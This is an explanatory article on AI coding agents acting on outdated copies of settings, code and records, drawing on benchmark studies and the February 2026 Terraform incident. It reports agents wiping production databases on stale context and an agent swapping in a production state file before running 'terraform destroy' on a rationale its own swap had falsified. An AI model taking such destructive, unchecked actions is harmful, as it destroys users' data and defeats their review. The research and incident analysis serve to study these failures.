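# When AI agents act on drifting copies or invented sources instead of the authoritative record

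## What is a shadow copy, and how does it come to differ from its source?

An AI agent is a large language model (LLM) that works in a loop. It calls a tool, such as a database query or a command that edits a file, reads the text that comes back, and chooses the next call. Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". Some jobs last for hours, during which an agent copies a lot of information from one place to another, such as a setting from a configuration file into a plan, a block of code from one program into another, or a figure from a database into a report. Most of this copying is harmless, but it causes problems when the original or the copy changes and someone keeps using the copy as though it were the original.

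The harness is the software around the model that runs its tool calls and decides what text it receives. The text the model receives at each step, including earlier tool results, is its context. Contexts have a size limit, so on a long job the harness has to drop or shorten some of what the agent read earlier.

An authoritative source is the one record that people have agreed to use to settle what is true about a matter. A product's price is the figure in the sales database only because the company decided so, and it could as easily have chosen a signed price list. An agent that finds different prices in two files can tell which is authoritative only if someone has written that down, because the figures alone don't show it.

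A shadow copy is a duplicate that an agent makes or carries and uses in place of the authoritative source, with nothing to keep the two in sync. (The term is unrelated to Shadow Copy, the Microsoft Windows backup feature that takes snapshots of files and disks.) Drift is the growing difference between a copy and its source after either one changes. A copy is stale if it was correct when recorded but a change in the source has since made it wrong.

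A harness can also go stale. *Scaling Managed Agents*, Anthropic's account of its hosted agent service, gives an example. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up tasks early as it neared its context limit, so engineers built context resets into the harness. When they ran the same harness with Claude Opus 4.5, the model no longer did this, and the resets were unnecessary. The code held a fact about the model that was true when the engineers wrote it but stopped being true when the model changed.

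### One price, four steps

Suppose a wholesaler keeps its prices in a database. A manager asks an agent to write a script that reports, every Monday, the value of the lamps in the warehouse at the current list price.

First, the agent copies a value. It queries the database, gets 40.00, and writes `lamp_price = 40.00` into the script. The script runs and the total is right.

Second, no link to the source remains. The line holds only a number, and the file doesn't record which table it came from or when the query was run.

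Third, one side changes. In June the sales department raises the price to €44 and updates the database, as it should. Nobody in sales warns the script's owner, because nobody in sales has heard of the script. (The change can also come from the other side: a colleague sets the line to 36 to see what a discount would do, and forgets to set it back.)

Fourth, someone acts on the copy. The script multiplies 500 lamps by 40 and reports €20,000 instead of the correct €22,000, so the manager insures the stock for too little.

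The pasted number causes no error when it goes out of date. If the agent had put the query in the script instead, the script would have fetched the price on every run, and there would have been no copy to drift. That version would crash if someone later renamed the table, which would be a nuisance, but the problem would be visible.

The failure requires all four steps, so preventing any one of them is enough. Replacing the number with a query removes the first. A comment that names the table and the time of reading repairs the second, provided somebody reads it. Such a comment is a crude form of lineage, a record of which inputs, in which versions, a piece of data came from. Freezing all prices for as long as anyone holds a copy would prevent the third, but sales departments need to be able to change prices. To prevent the fourth, the script or agent can run a version check before acting,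 comparing the version it read with the current one.

An old number can still be correct. An invoice from May that shows €40 records what a customer paid in May, so the June increase does not make it wrong. The script goes wrong because it is supposed to report the current price.

### The same fault in databases, programs and caches

Database designers met this problem half a century ago and called it the update anomaly. Edgar Codd proposed the relational model, which arranges data in linked tables, in 1970. He and others then developed the normal forms, a series of design rules that keep a table from repeating the same fact. Kent (1983), in *A Simple Guide to Five Normal Forms in Relational Database Theory*, explains the idea with an inventory record that lists a part, a warehouse, a quantity and the warehouse's address. The address is a fact about the warehouse alone, but this design repeats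 it in the record of every part stored there. If the warehouse moves, someone has to update all of those records, and if they miss a few, the database will hold two addresses for one warehouse. If the warehouse runs out of parts, there may be no record left to hold its address. Kent splits the record into one for the part, warehouse and quantity and another for the warehouse and its address, so that each address is stored only once.

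Kent admits that this fix complicates some searches. A program looking for the addresses of all warehouses that stock a certain part now has to search two kinds of record and match them up. His rules assume that people will update the data often, and he sees no need to apply them in full where speed matters. So even database designers did not treat every copy as a mistake.

In another of Kent's examples, the records of two brothers give their father's address as "123 Main St., New York" and "123 Main Street, NYC". A person recognises these as the same address, but a program that compares the text letter by letter treats them as different. Language models reword text whenever they summarise it, and reworded copies are harder to find and check than exact ones.

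Normal forms apply only inside a database. Outside it, programmers have the rule "don't repeat yourself", from Andy Hunt and Dave Thomas's book *The Pragmatic Programmer* (1999). In an interview with Venners (2003), *Orthogonality and the DRY Principle*, Thomas complained that most people think the rule is about duplicate code. He meant that every piece of knowledge in a system, including database designs, test plans and documentation, should have a single authoritative representation. If there are two or three, he said, they will most likely "fall out of step with each other", and even if they don't, maintaining them in parallel is a headache.

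Hunt and Thomas allow copies if a tool generates them from the authoritative version. Thomas calls these copies non-authoritative work products, and people rerun the tool after a change to update them. Venners had a program that read a database's definition and generated the layer of C code between the database and the rest of the software, and he reran it whenever the database changed. Hunt cautioned that a generator takes effort to build and is worthwhile only where you expect a good deal of change. The lamp price in the script is also a non-authoritative copy, but no tool generates it.

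A cache is a store of copies kept for speed. *Cold, Hard Cache*, a column by Kode Vicious, argues that anyone can build a cache but maintaining one takes skill, especially removing stale copies when the original changes. A system can check for changes and still serve a stale copy. In one of the column's examples, a deployment system judges whether a copy is current by when the file last changed, but only to the minute. If someone deploys, edits a file and deploys again within the same minute, the system treats the old copy as current. The system can also miss a change if it watches one file while the relevant setting is in another file that the first one points to.

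Web caches work to formal rules. Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, in *HTTP Caching*, the internet standard of June 2022, give each stored response a freshness lifetime, which the server that produced it usually sets. The test is one line:

`response_is_fresh = (freshness_lifetime > current_age)`

Age here is the time since the server generated the response or last confirmed it. Once the lifetime runs out, the standard calls the response "stale", and the cache will normally check with the server that it is still valid before using it again. Unlike the staleness of the lamp price, this kind depends only on elapsed time. The lifetime is the server's estimate of how long the page will go without an important change. The page may still be unchanged when the lifetime runs out, or it may change a second after the cache stores it, in which case the cached copy still counts as fresh until the lifetime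 ends.

Two of the standard's rules are stricter than anything in the lamp example. A cache without a clock must check a stored response with the server every time it uses it. Before replying to any request that could change data, a cache must forward the request to the server.

### What agents add

An agent's context is also a store of copies, usually without those rules. tianpan.co's *The Stale World Model Problem in Long-Running Agents* describes it as a snapshot of the outside world with an expiry time that most systems never specify. In the post's opening example, an agent reads a file at turn 3 of a job, another process edits the file at turn 17, and at turn 31 the agent writes back a modified version of what it first read, overwriting the newer edit without any error. The example is hypothetical, but it requires only two writers, one file and no check before the write.

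An agent's copy can easily become outdated because tools return plain text. In Anthropic's hosted service, every tool call consists of a name and an input, and returns a string. That string doesn't update when its source changes, as a linked spreadsheet cell would, so the price in the agent's context stays at 40 even after the sales department raises it. An office worker might hear about the increase at lunch, but the agent learns of it only if a later tool call returns it or the harness inserts a notice.

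Agents can also copy information with very little effort, and they do it more on long jobs. When a conversation nears the context limit, the harness may have the model summarise it and start again from the summary, which Anthropic calls compaction. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the new context holds the summary and the five most recently opened files. Agents also write notes to files and read them back later. A lead agent may send out sub-agents, each of which can read tens of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that models process) and return a summary of one or two thousand.

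In a job like that, the lamp price ends up in the database, the query result, the compaction summary, the notes file and the script. Only the database is authoritative. The other four copies can appear in an afternoon without anyone having decided to keep them.

When the session ends, the agent forgets the copy it made. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic's engineers as saying of long-running agents that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". The essay *Long-running Agents* lists this as one of three obstacles that every such agent faces. A person who typed the price in by hand may remember in June that it is there and needs changing. An agent that opens the script in June has only the file and any notes an earlier session left. A bare number in the file looks the same whether someone checked it this morning or a year ago.

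Like the query in the script, Anthropic's "just in time" approach reads data when it is needed. The agent keeps file paths, saved queries and web links, and loads the data itself only when a step calls for it. Claude Code searches for source files as it works, so it has no prepared index that could go out of date, although it still loads its instruction file, CLAUDE.md, at the start. Anthropic acknowledges that looking things up during the job is slower than working from data prepared beforehand. The approach also shortens the gap between reading and acting but doesn't close it, because the text becomes a snapshot again as soon as it is in the context. Still, an agent can easily look up a price before every use, which few clerks would have the patience to do.

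Even a full log of the job can't show whether a copy is still current. Anthropic's hosted service records every event of a session in a log outside the context, so that the harness can recover what a summary left out. That log shows what price a query returned at ten o'clock, but someone has to query the database again to get the price at noon.

### Stale, wrong from the start, or never there

Suppose someone finds 40 in the script and 44 in the database. The script's copy may have been correct once and become outdated, as in the story above. If so, reading the database again corrects it.

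The copy may also have been wrong when the agent made it. Perhaps the agent read the wrong row, mistook the trade price for the list price, or used an old price list from a shared folder and never queried the database. Summarizing can also introduce errors. Anthropic warns that overly aggressive compaction loses details whose importance shows only later, and "€40 on orders of a hundred or more" can become "€40". A version check does not catch these errors, because the versions match if the database has not changed since the agent read it. Someone has to compare the values. If the database keeps a price history, it can be used to tell whether the copy went stale or was wrong from the start. If the list price was 40 on the day the agent wrote the line, the copy went stale, and if it was already 44, the agent got it wrong.

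In other cases the source never existed. Suppose the script carries the comment "price as per list PL-2291, approved in March", but there was never a list PL-2291. The comment is a fabricated reference, which is a pointer to a paper, record, package or decision that does not exist. Invented citations are the best-known kind. This differs from drift because there is no original to re-read and correct the copy against. The price beside the comment may still be correct. A failed search for the list does not prove that it was invented, because people also move, rename and delete real documents. The comment does harm that a bare number would not, because a careful reader might check an unexplained 40 but has a reason not to when it comes with a list number and an approval date.

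## What happens when a setting changes after the agent has read it?

An agent maintains the code for an online shop. It reads a configuration file that sets the free-shipping threshold at 100, and the harness adds the file's text to the context. Someone then lowers the threshold to 50. When a user asks whether an order of 60 ships free, the agent wrongly answers no. Liu, Fang and Qian (2026) tested this case with a working agent in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*. The agent could have found the new threshold with one tool call, but its context still contained the old one, with no sign that it was out of date.

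Liu and his co-authors define a stale reading by comparing it with a fresh one. If `o_i` is the text that came back when the agent read a resource `R` at step `i`, then at a later step `j`:

`stale(o_i, j)  ⇔  o_i is in the context at step j, and o_i ≠ read_j(R)`

A model has to read `R` again to work out the right-hand side, because it can't do so by reasoning more about the text it already has.

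Many harnesses only add to the context. *CORVUS* (2026) reports that if an agent reads a file twice, the context keeps both versions, and if the file changes after a single read, the context keeps only the old version, which misleads later edits. Agents do reread files fairly often (834 of 3,207 file reads in the paper's experiments with Claude Sonnet 4 were repeats), but rereading helps only if it happens after the change and before the agent acts. *CORVUS* proposes a harness that fetches the latest contents of all relevant files before each reasoning step.

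In computer security, this gap has long been called "time of check to time of use". A program checks a condition, assumes it still holds, and acts after something has changed it. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) looked for the gap in 66 ordinary agent tasks involving banking, chat, travel and office software. In 56 of them, one step read something and a later step assumed it had stayed the same. Rewording users' requests to discourage such plans cut the number of vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53. The gap between the two steps averaged 1.7 seconds in their chat tests, but it can last an afternoon in a coding session.

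### A guard that watches one file

Claude Code has a partial defence. If a file changes on disk after the agent reads it, the harness can block the agent's next write to that file and return an error message with an instruction to read it again. This is meant to prevent accidents like the one in the earlier example, where an agent at turn 31 overwrote an edit from turn 17.

According to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, Claude Code before version 2.1.208 refused any edit to a file that had changed since the agent last read it. Now the edit can go through if the exact text the agent wants to replace appears only once in the current file. The harness then adds a note that the file has other changes. Otherwise, the agent has to read the file again. The requirement to read a file before overwriting it doesn't apply to new files, since they have no contents to lose.

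All of this concerns the file the agent is writing to. Suppose the agent reads `REQUIRE_AUTH = False` in `config.py`, a colleague changes the line to `True`, and the agent then writes `False` into a new file called `prod_settings.py`. Nobody else has changed `prod_settings.py`, because it didn't exist until now. To catch the error, the harness would need a record that the `False` in the new file came from a particular line in `config.py`. The model produces the new file as plain text, which doesn't record where the value came from. The pasted lamp price also had no link to its source.

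### The Backslash experiment

Backslash Security, which sells protection for AI agents on employees' computers, measured how often an agent acts on a setting that has changed since the agent read it. The study, *When your coding agent acts on a fact that has already changed* (Rapoport, 2026), tested Claude Code 2.1.247 with two Anthropic models, Sonnet 5 and the stronger Opus 5.

Each run had two steps within one session. First, the agent read a configuration file, and Rapoport recorded what it saw. Then the machine changed in an everyday way, through a switch to another branch of the code, a download of colleagues' changes, or a saved edit. In the second step, Rapoport asked for a routine job that depended on the value the agent had read. Claude Code ran in auto mode, where a classifier, not a person, decides which actions to let through. Rapoport scored the files each run left behind and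 ignored what the agent said about them.

Every run with a change had a matched control run without one, and no agent wrote a wrong value in a control run, which links the failures to the change. The controls can't show whether agents tend to re-read the setting, though, because the old value is still correct in those runs and an agent can pass without checking it again.

Each model had twelve runs per scenario. The last two columns count the runs in which the failure occurred.

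| Scenario | What changed between the steps | Failure | Sonnet 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication flag | `REQUIRE_AUTH` went from False to True | production settings with authentication off | 10 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| API key | a new key replaced a leaked one | old key in the deploy script | 0 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Database host | `database.yml` named a new host | old host in the connection code | 11 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
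| Database wipe | a branch switch turned `DB_ENV` from dev to prod | cleanup script runs against production | 10 of 12 | 5 of 12 |

Opus wrote the current database host in 11 runs, so it must have read the file again. It never wrote the current key, and Rapoport doesn't explain the difference.

Sonnet's zero has a clearer cause. The request was for a deploy script with the key "written as a literal". In eight runs Sonnet wrote a script that loads the key from the `.env` file every time it runs, and in the other four it described what it would do and asked before writing one. Like the lamp report with a query in it, that script has no copy to go stale. Sonnet probably chose this design for security rather than to prevent staleness. It wrote in a comment that the purpose was to avoid hardcoded secrets, which is a standard security rule, and it copied the authentication flag, which isn't secret,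 in 10 of 12 runs.

The wipe involved a script, `reset_db.sh`, that reads `db.conf` when it runs and empties whichever database that file names. The agent read `DB_ENV=dev` and reported it. Then came a switch to the release branch, where `db.conf` names production. Rapoport put the command into a four-part chore: note the current branch, clear the test data by running the script, delete some temporary files, and report back. (He also tried asking for the wipe directly, but a permission rule blocked both control runs there, so that comparison was useless.)

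Sonnet emptied the production database in 10 of 12 runs, then reported the damage instead of claiming success. In 7 runs, Opus opened `db.conf` again just before running the script, found `prod` where it had earlier read `dev`, and stopped. In the other 5, it ran the script, checked afterwards, and restored the data with git, the version-control system. This worked because the "database" was a text file tracked by git, unlike a real production database.

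The stale copy here was in the agent's context, not in any file, and it made the command look harmless. The script read the current setting, just as Sonnet's deploy script read the current key, which is how it reached production. If someone had pasted `dev` into the script, the production data would have survived. Reading a value at the last moment keeps it correct, but it also means the same command can do something different than it would have an hour earlier.

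It would also have looked harmless to a person asked to approve it, because `./reset_db.sh` is the same text whichever database it empties. Rapoport recommends that approval requests show what a command resolves to, such as the environment or host it will affect. He also suggests telling the agent to re-read the source in the same turn that it writes the value elsewhere, and starting a new session after every branch switch.

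The chore did contain a clue, since an agent that worked through the list in order had the name of the release branch in its context before it ran the script. The name didn't reveal what `db.conf` contained, but it was a reason to check the file. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that agents often fail to act on such clues. In 68 of the failed runs it examined, or 72%, evidence against the error was already in the record before the failure showed. Agents acted on that evidence in 7 of those runs, never mentioned it in 41, and acknowledged it but carried on in 19.

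Backslash sells a product for this kind of problem, which is one reason to want someone else to replicate its results. The databases in its test were only text files with a couple of account rows each. Rapoport warns that rates vary between batches, but the two rates cited for Sonnet are close: it wrote the old host in 5 of 6 runs in one batch and 11 of 12 in another. The small sample is a bigger problem. For a result of 10 in 12 runs, the 95% confidence interval is about 55% to 95%. The gap between the models on the database host (11 runs against 1) is far too wide to be luck, but the gap on the wipe (10 against 5) might be. If both models were equally likely to run the script, a difference at least that large would still occur about 9% of the time.

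Rapoport changed something in every run, so his rates also apply only to cases where something has changed. He didn't measure how often a setting changes while an agent is working, or how often the change matters. He calls his figures a floor because the value was still recent in the context and he tested only one of several ways an agent's information can stop matching the record. That is a guess, because he didn't test longer sessions.

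Rapoport writes that nothing in the harness alerted the models. Yet AI Productivity's *Claude Code Gets Smarter About File Changes It Couldn't Show You* describes a reminder, added in version 2.1.124, that the model receives when a user has edited a file mid-session and the harness had no room to show the change. The notice is short and comes from a third party, so it is weak evidence. If it is right, the version Backslash tested may have had some way of announcing edits, and it's unclear whether the reminders weren't sent in these runs or were sent and made no difference.

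### Controlled tests of the same effect

In *EnvOS*, Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026) at QpiAI, a company in Bangalore, ran a stricter test of the same two models. Two workshops at the NeurIPS 2026 machine-learning conference accepted the paper. The researchers fixed the tasks, scoring and statistics before running any model. Their software changed a value only after the application had served the old one to the agent, so a run could count as stale only if the agent had seen the old value.

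In one task, the agent books a clinic appointment using mail, a calendar and a booking portal. After the portal has shown a session's location, the software changes that location. Opus 5 succeeded in 0 of 16 runs when the confirmation step showed nothing extra. It succeeded in 2 of 16 when that step included a reminder to check and a link to the original record, and it followed the link in only one of those 16 runs. It succeeded in 15 of 16 when the step showed the new location.

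In the other task the agent approves an insurance claim:

`approved = min(claimed − deductible, current limit)`

For example, a claim of 1,000 might have a deductible of 100 and a limit that drops from 800 to 600 while the agent works. The correct amount is then 600, but an agent using the old limit approves 800. Opus got 10 of 10 right without help because it reopened the policy after the change in every run. Sonnet 5 got 1 of 10 right without help and 9 of 10 when the approval page showed the policy again. With the same help, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview went from 0 to 5 of 10, a gain too small to pass the statistical test set in advance. Sonnet's gain passed that test but not a stricter correction for all twelve tests in the paper.

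Without help, Opus failed every clinic booking and passed every insurance claim. This may be partly because the insurance instructions mention the policy in force at approval, which is almost a direction to check it, while the clinic instructions have no similar hint. Kadu and colleagues didn't vary the wording, so this is only a plausible guess. They also used a synthetic workplace and ran each instance once per condition. They capped the number of actions (48 in the clinic), and showing the agent the value saved it some of those actions as well as correcting it.

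Liu and colleagues, the Hong Kong group behind the free-shipping example, also ran a larger test. They took 40 questions that an agent can answer from a folder of documents and altered a key fact in the documents. They restored the file as soon as the agent had read the altered text. Without the alteration, each of three models answered all 40 questions correctly. With it, Claude Sonnet 5 answered 20 correctly, GLM 5.2 answered 15 and DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 24. The questions come from a public set built on Wikipedia, so the models may have known some answers from training, and the results may understate how much they relied on the altered text.

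Simply alerting the models that a file had changed raised the scores to 26, 23 and 31. In the detailed records for GLM, the model was right in 17 of 18 cases when it reread the file after the alert but in only 6 of 22 when it didn't, which explains why the alert didn't help more. The clinic reminder had a similar limitation, since it worked only if the agent checked, and the agent seldom did. Replacing the old text in the context brought all three models back to 40 of 40. But the prototype detects only edits made through one particular tool, and it doesn't revise plans or summaries that the agent has already drawn from the old text.

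Other benchmarks show related failures. *STT-Arena* (2026), a set of tasks in which conditions change in space and time, lists acting on an outdated state as a dominant failure. For example, agents retry a route after it has been blocked. Ren and Zhang (2026), in *When Nothing Announces the Change*, changed databases between sessions and counted 143 actions on the wrong target by agents with ordinary memory, against 1 by agents with no memory. These results make it unlikely that Backslash's result is due only to one vendor's set-up. How often an agent rechecks the setting on its own varies a great deal, even for the same model.

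### What a Terraform state file does

Alexey Grigorev, founder of the online learning community DataTalks.Club, lost a real database in a similar way in February 2026. He was working with Claude Code when it deleted the production system behind his courses. Understanding what happened requires knowing how Terraform keeps its records.

Terraform is a tool for "infrastructure as code". As *RIVA* (2026) explains, operators write down the servers, networks and databases they want in configuration files, and the tool creates them. Terraform also keeps a state file, which lists what it has already created and the identifier of each real resource. `terraform plan` compares the configuration with the state file and lists the differences. `terraform apply` carries them out. `terraform destroy` deletes the resources that the state file lists. Leaving aside changes to existing resources:

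`apply creates: whatever is in the configuration but not in the state file`

`destroy deletes: whatever is in the state file`

The state file is therefore the authoritative source for which real resources the commands refer to. Terraform doesn't search the cloud account for resources missing from the file. By default, the file is stored in a folder on the computer that ran the commands.

### The night of 26 February

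In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, from his newsletter alexeyondata, Grigorev describes moving a second project's website to AWS, Amazon's cloud service. Claude Code advised him to keep the site separate from the course platform, but he added it to the platform's existing Terraform setup because sharing a private network would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

Around ten in the evening, Grigorev let the agent run `plan` and then `apply`. He had recently changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one, though he assumed it was in S3, Amazon's online file storage. Without that file, Terraform treated the whole platform as missing and began to build it again. In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he recalled a plan to create a hundred resources when he had expected five or six. He had switched off permission prompts, so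 the agent was already applying the plan while he was still taking this in. He stopped it, but it had already created some duplicates.

Grigorev told the agent to use Amazon's command-line tool to identify the new resources, and to delete only those. Meanwhile, he archived the Terraform folder on his old computer, including its state file, and copied the archive across. He pointed the agent to it so that it could compare the new resources with the old. He didn't notice when the agent unpacked the archive into the working folder and replaced that evening's state file with the one from the old computer.

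The agent then had trouble with the deletions and turned to `terraform destroy`. By his account, the agent reasoned that removing the resources through Terraform would be "cleaner and simpler" because Terraform had created them. That reasoning was sound until the agent unpacked the archive.

| State file in the folder | What it listed | What `terraform destroy` would delete |
|---|---|---|
| None, on the new computer | nothing | nothing |
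| The file from that evening | the duplicates | the duplicates |
| The file from the old computer | the production platform | the production platform |

The file from the old computer was older, but it recorded production accurately, which is why the command was so thorough. It would even have left any remaining duplicates in place, because they weren't on the list.

Retellings tend to leave out this step. In her Fortune report, *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, Nolan (2026) blames a mistake in setting up the new laptop, which left the automation unable to tell the live system from the duplicates. She doesn't mention the second state file. But the file missing from the new laptop explains only why there were duplicates. If the agent had run `destroy` with that evening's state file still in place, the courses would have stayed online.

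The command deleted the database, the network, the load balancers and the rest of the platform. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. Grigorev expected to restore it from the previous night's backup, but AWS had deleted the automatic backups along with the database. He upgraded his support plan, which added about 10% to his bill, and Amazon's engineers found a snapshot that he couldn't see in his own account. They used it to restore the database 24 hours after the deletion. One of the restored tables, which held course answers, had 1,943,200 rows.

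### The user's error or the agent's?

"This incident was my fault", Grigorev wrote. He had let the agent run `plan`, `apply` and `destroy`, giving up what he calls the last safety layer. Several of his other decisions support his view. He rejected advice that would have kept the two projects apart, turned off the permission prompts, let the `destroy` command run even though he knew it was coming, and gave the agent the archive before checking that the cleanup had finished. Nolan recounts a Financial Times report of an AWS outage after engineers let Amazon's Kiro coding agent make changes. Amazon likewise attributed the outage to "user error".

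Grigorev defended the agent to Rootly, but something he said is the basis of the case against it. He said that if he had been working by hand, he would never have unpacked the production state into the working folder and then run `destroy`, because he knows exactly what that does. He let the agent run the command because he thought it would destroy only the duplicates. The agent had swapped in the production state itself, and its session record included that step, yet it justified `destroy` with a reason that the swap had made false. It also didn't need to unpack the archive into the working folder. Grigorev had supplied the archive for comparison, and any other folder would have worked.

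Here the agent changed which record was in force, and the person, relying on the old record, agreed to a command. In the Backslash wipe experiment, the agent was the one relying on outdated information, after the branch changed.

I don't excuse the agent, but a review would probably have caught the mistake. By default, `terraform destroy` lists what it will delete and waits for someone to type "yes", and a production database on that list is hard to miss.

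Grigorev's timeline describes the destructive command as an "auto-approve" one, which skips that question. So he is right about who was responsible, but the swap explains why an experienced Terraform user could see the command run and notice nothing wrong.

The evidence for either reading comes from one person's memory, and his two accounts differ in a way that matters for blame. In the alexeyondata post, the agent announces that it will run `destroy`, while in the interview it suggests the idea and he agrees.

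Afterwards he moved the state file to S3, so that every computer uses the same one. That would have prevented the duplicates and the cleanup that followed. But `destroy` would still delete production whenever the shared file lists it. To guard against that, he turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS, and gave the new site its own Terraform project, as the agent had originally advised. He now keeps backups that don't depend on the database or on Terraform, and an automatic job tests them every night by restoring a copy. In the newsletter he also wrote that agents no longer run his Terraform commands, and that he reads each plan and runs it himself.

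He has less faith in blocking particular commands, because a capable agent can find another way to do the same thing. He told Rootly that it's safer to give the agent no way to reach production. He hasn't done this himself and still uses a single AWS account, because separate ones seemed like too much overhead for one person.

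## Why do coding agents write a second version of code that already exists?

An online shop can give the wrong answer about free shipping even when all its code reads the current threshold. Suppose the checkout has a function (a named piece of code that other code can run, or "call") that decides whether an order ships free. It adds up the basket, subtracts discounts and compares the result with the threshold. Months later, someone asks an agent for a banner that tells customers how much more they need to spend. The agent writes a dozen lines that repeat the calculation instead of calling the checkout function, and every test passes because the two versions give the same result.

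Then the shop decides that gift cards no longer count towards the total. A developer changes the checkout function and considers the job done. The banner still counts gift cards, so some customers are told they have free shipping and are then charged for it at checkout.

The banner's code is a shadow copy of a rule, which is harder to find than a copied setting. A developer who searches the project for `REQUIRE_AUTH` will find every file that mentions it. But the agent wrote the banner's sum from scratch, with its own variable names and order of steps, so searching for a line of the checkout function may not find it.

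Human programmers also duplicate code often, and they call the copies clones. In *Do Code Clones Matter?*, Juergens, Deissenboeck and colleagues (2009) give an example from Sysiphus, an open-source collaboration tool that contains two copies of a function for building a list of links. Someone added a check to one copy for the case where there is nothing to list. The other copy lacks the check and can crash.

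### The RepoReuse benchmark

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, measured how often agents write a second version of existing code. Their benchmark, RepoReuse, has 75 chains of five tasks. Each chain adds to one of five established Python libraries, such as the charting library seaborn. For each task, the agent gets a request for about three new functions and writes them into a new file, which stays in the library for the next task. Each task starts a new session, so the agent knows its earlier work only from the files and a note in the request.

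OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the requests and a reference solution to each. A program then checked that the reference solution calls certain existing functions, which became the turn's reuse targets. From turn 2 onwards, a turn has on average 1.9 targets in the original library and 2.4 among the functions the agent wrote earlier. The request never names the library targets, because finding them is part of the task, but it lists and describes the agent's own earlier functions and encourages the agent to reuse them.

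Ma and colleagues ran four models (GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek-v4.1-flash, Qwen3.7-plus and GLM-5.3) in two harnesses, the minimal mini-SWE-agent and the fuller OpenCode, for a total of 3,000 turns. For each turn, they recorded recall (the share of targets where the agent opened at least one line) and reuse (the share of targets that its new code calls). They also counted re-implementations, using an 80% rule.

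To see how the rule works, say the checkout function is called `ships_free` and itself calls five functions: `basket_total`, `member_discount`, `delivery_zone`, `convert_currency` and `read_threshold`. The agent's new file never calls `ships_free`. The test is then:

`(calls in ships_free that the new file also makes) / (all calls in ships_free) ≥ 0.8`

If the new file calls four of the five, the share is 80%, and the file counts as containing a second version of `ships_free`. Calling three gives a share of 60%, which doesn't count. The rule ignores Python's built-in functions and skips any target that makes fewer than three other calls. If a target makes three or four, the new file has to make all of them to count, since three out of four is only 75%.

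This measure is rough because it misses cases where an agent also rewrites the helper functions, and it can flag code that uses the same helpers for another purpose.

The table averages the eight combinations of model and harness.

| | First turn | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Library targets the agent read | 83.6% | 35.4% |
| Library targets its code called | 64.5% | 61.2% |
| Its own earlier functions that its code called | 83.9% (turn 2) | 69.1% |
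| Chains containing a re-implementation | 13.8% | 50.8% |

Meanwhile, Ma and colleagues say that the agents' test pass rates "barely move", although they publish only averages over all turns (71% to 92% of tests, depending on the combination). Someone watching only the test results would have seen nothing wrong.

The rise from 13.8% to 50.8% may reflect duplicates accumulating at a steady rate rather than an agent getting worse. Once a chain contains a duplicate, it counts at every later turn, so the share can only go up. If every turn carried the same 13.8% chance of adding a duplicate, the share of chains with at least one by turn 5 would be 1 − 0.862⁵, or about 52%, close to the observed 50.8%. Even a steady rate is a problem for a project that runs for years.

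The falling reuse of the agent's own functions is better evidence of a decline within the chain, but some of the bypassed functions may have been faulty. The agents passed every test in only 28% to 72% of turns, and code from failed turns stayed in the library. An agent that finds a faulty function and isn't allowed to edit it has a good reason to write another.

### Not finding the code, and finding it but not using it

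An agent can duplicate a function because it never saw the original, or it can read the original and write its own version anyway. A better search tool would help only in the first case.

Agents were more likely to call a library target if they had read it, and the combinations that read the most lines generally found the most targets. Over the five turns, agents read much less and recall fell by 48 points, but the share of library targets they called fell by only about 3 points. By turn 5 they were calling many functions they hadn't opened that turn, plausibly because they had seen the calls in their own earlier files.

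The agents had little trouble finding their own code. Every combination opened at least 98.9% of those targets but called only 67% to 86% of them. Opening a single line counts as reading, so the 98.9% figure is generous. Still, Ma and colleagues describe a case in which the agent read the whole function.

In that case, DeepSeek-v4.1-flash was working on seaborn. At turn 4 it wrote a function that centres numbers within groups by subtracting each group's average from its members. The turn 5 request was for summaries of centred values for each category, and it listed the turn 4 function by name. The agent read the source but didn't import it, and rewrote the conversion, grouping and centring in 262 lines. The reference solution calls the existing function and is 68 lines long. The agent's version passed all ten tests. This duplication happened even though DeepSeek reused the most code of the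 four models.

Ma and colleagues attribute the gap to the agent's "own disposition to build on existing code", which mostly restates the problem. The delivery instructions may be part of the explanation. They told agents to reuse existing modules where it made sense, but also not to modify existing files. A programmer who finds a function that almost fits would normally adapt it or move the common part into a shared helper, but the agents could do neither. The turn 4 function returned its results as plain rows of values, which were slightly awkward to use in further sums, and the agent had to use the function as it was or write a new one.

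Agents may also duplicate code because writing it takes them so little time. Most people would rather call a function than type 262 lines, which keeps some duplicates out of a project, but an agent produces those lines in a minute or two. Models may well share a human habit too. Kapser and Godfrey (2008), in *"Cloning considered harmful" considered harmful*, note that programmers sometimes repeat a common solution from memory without realising they are creating a clone. A model trained on a vast amount of code has many common solutions to repeat. None of these explanations has been tested directly.

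### A list of functions or the full source

Ma and colleagues tested whether telling the agent more about its earlier work helps. They used Qwen3.7-plus in OpenCode, the combination with the most duplicated chains by turn 5, and changed only the note about previous turns. The agent's earlier files were in the library every time.

| Note in the request | Own functions called | Chains with a duplicate by turn 5 | Tests passed |
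|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 89.3% | 72.4% |
| List of interfaces | 67.8% | 69.3% | 71.9% |
| Complete source code | 29.2% | 94.7% | 70.2% |

An interface here is a function's name, its inputs, what it returns and what it does. Giving agents a list of interfaces more than doubled their reuse of existing code, while giving them the complete source did no better than giving them no note. Ma and colleagues conclude that agents need a compact map of what code exists and where.

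But only the list came with encouragement to reuse the functions. The source note presented the files without comment, and the general line about reusing existing modules was the same in all three conditions. So the list may have worked because it was short, because it encouraged reuse, or both. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't separate these explanations. A fourth condition, with the full source and the same encouragement, would have done so. Knowing where to find the functions doesn't explain the difference, because both notes said which module each function was in.

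The list also had a cost. With it, the agent opened 13.5 files a turn instead of 27.7, and it called 50.5% of the library targets instead of 58.9%. It relied on the list and looked around less, so it missed code that the list didn't cover. (A list of functions is itself a copy, and can go stale like any other.)

### Larger programs

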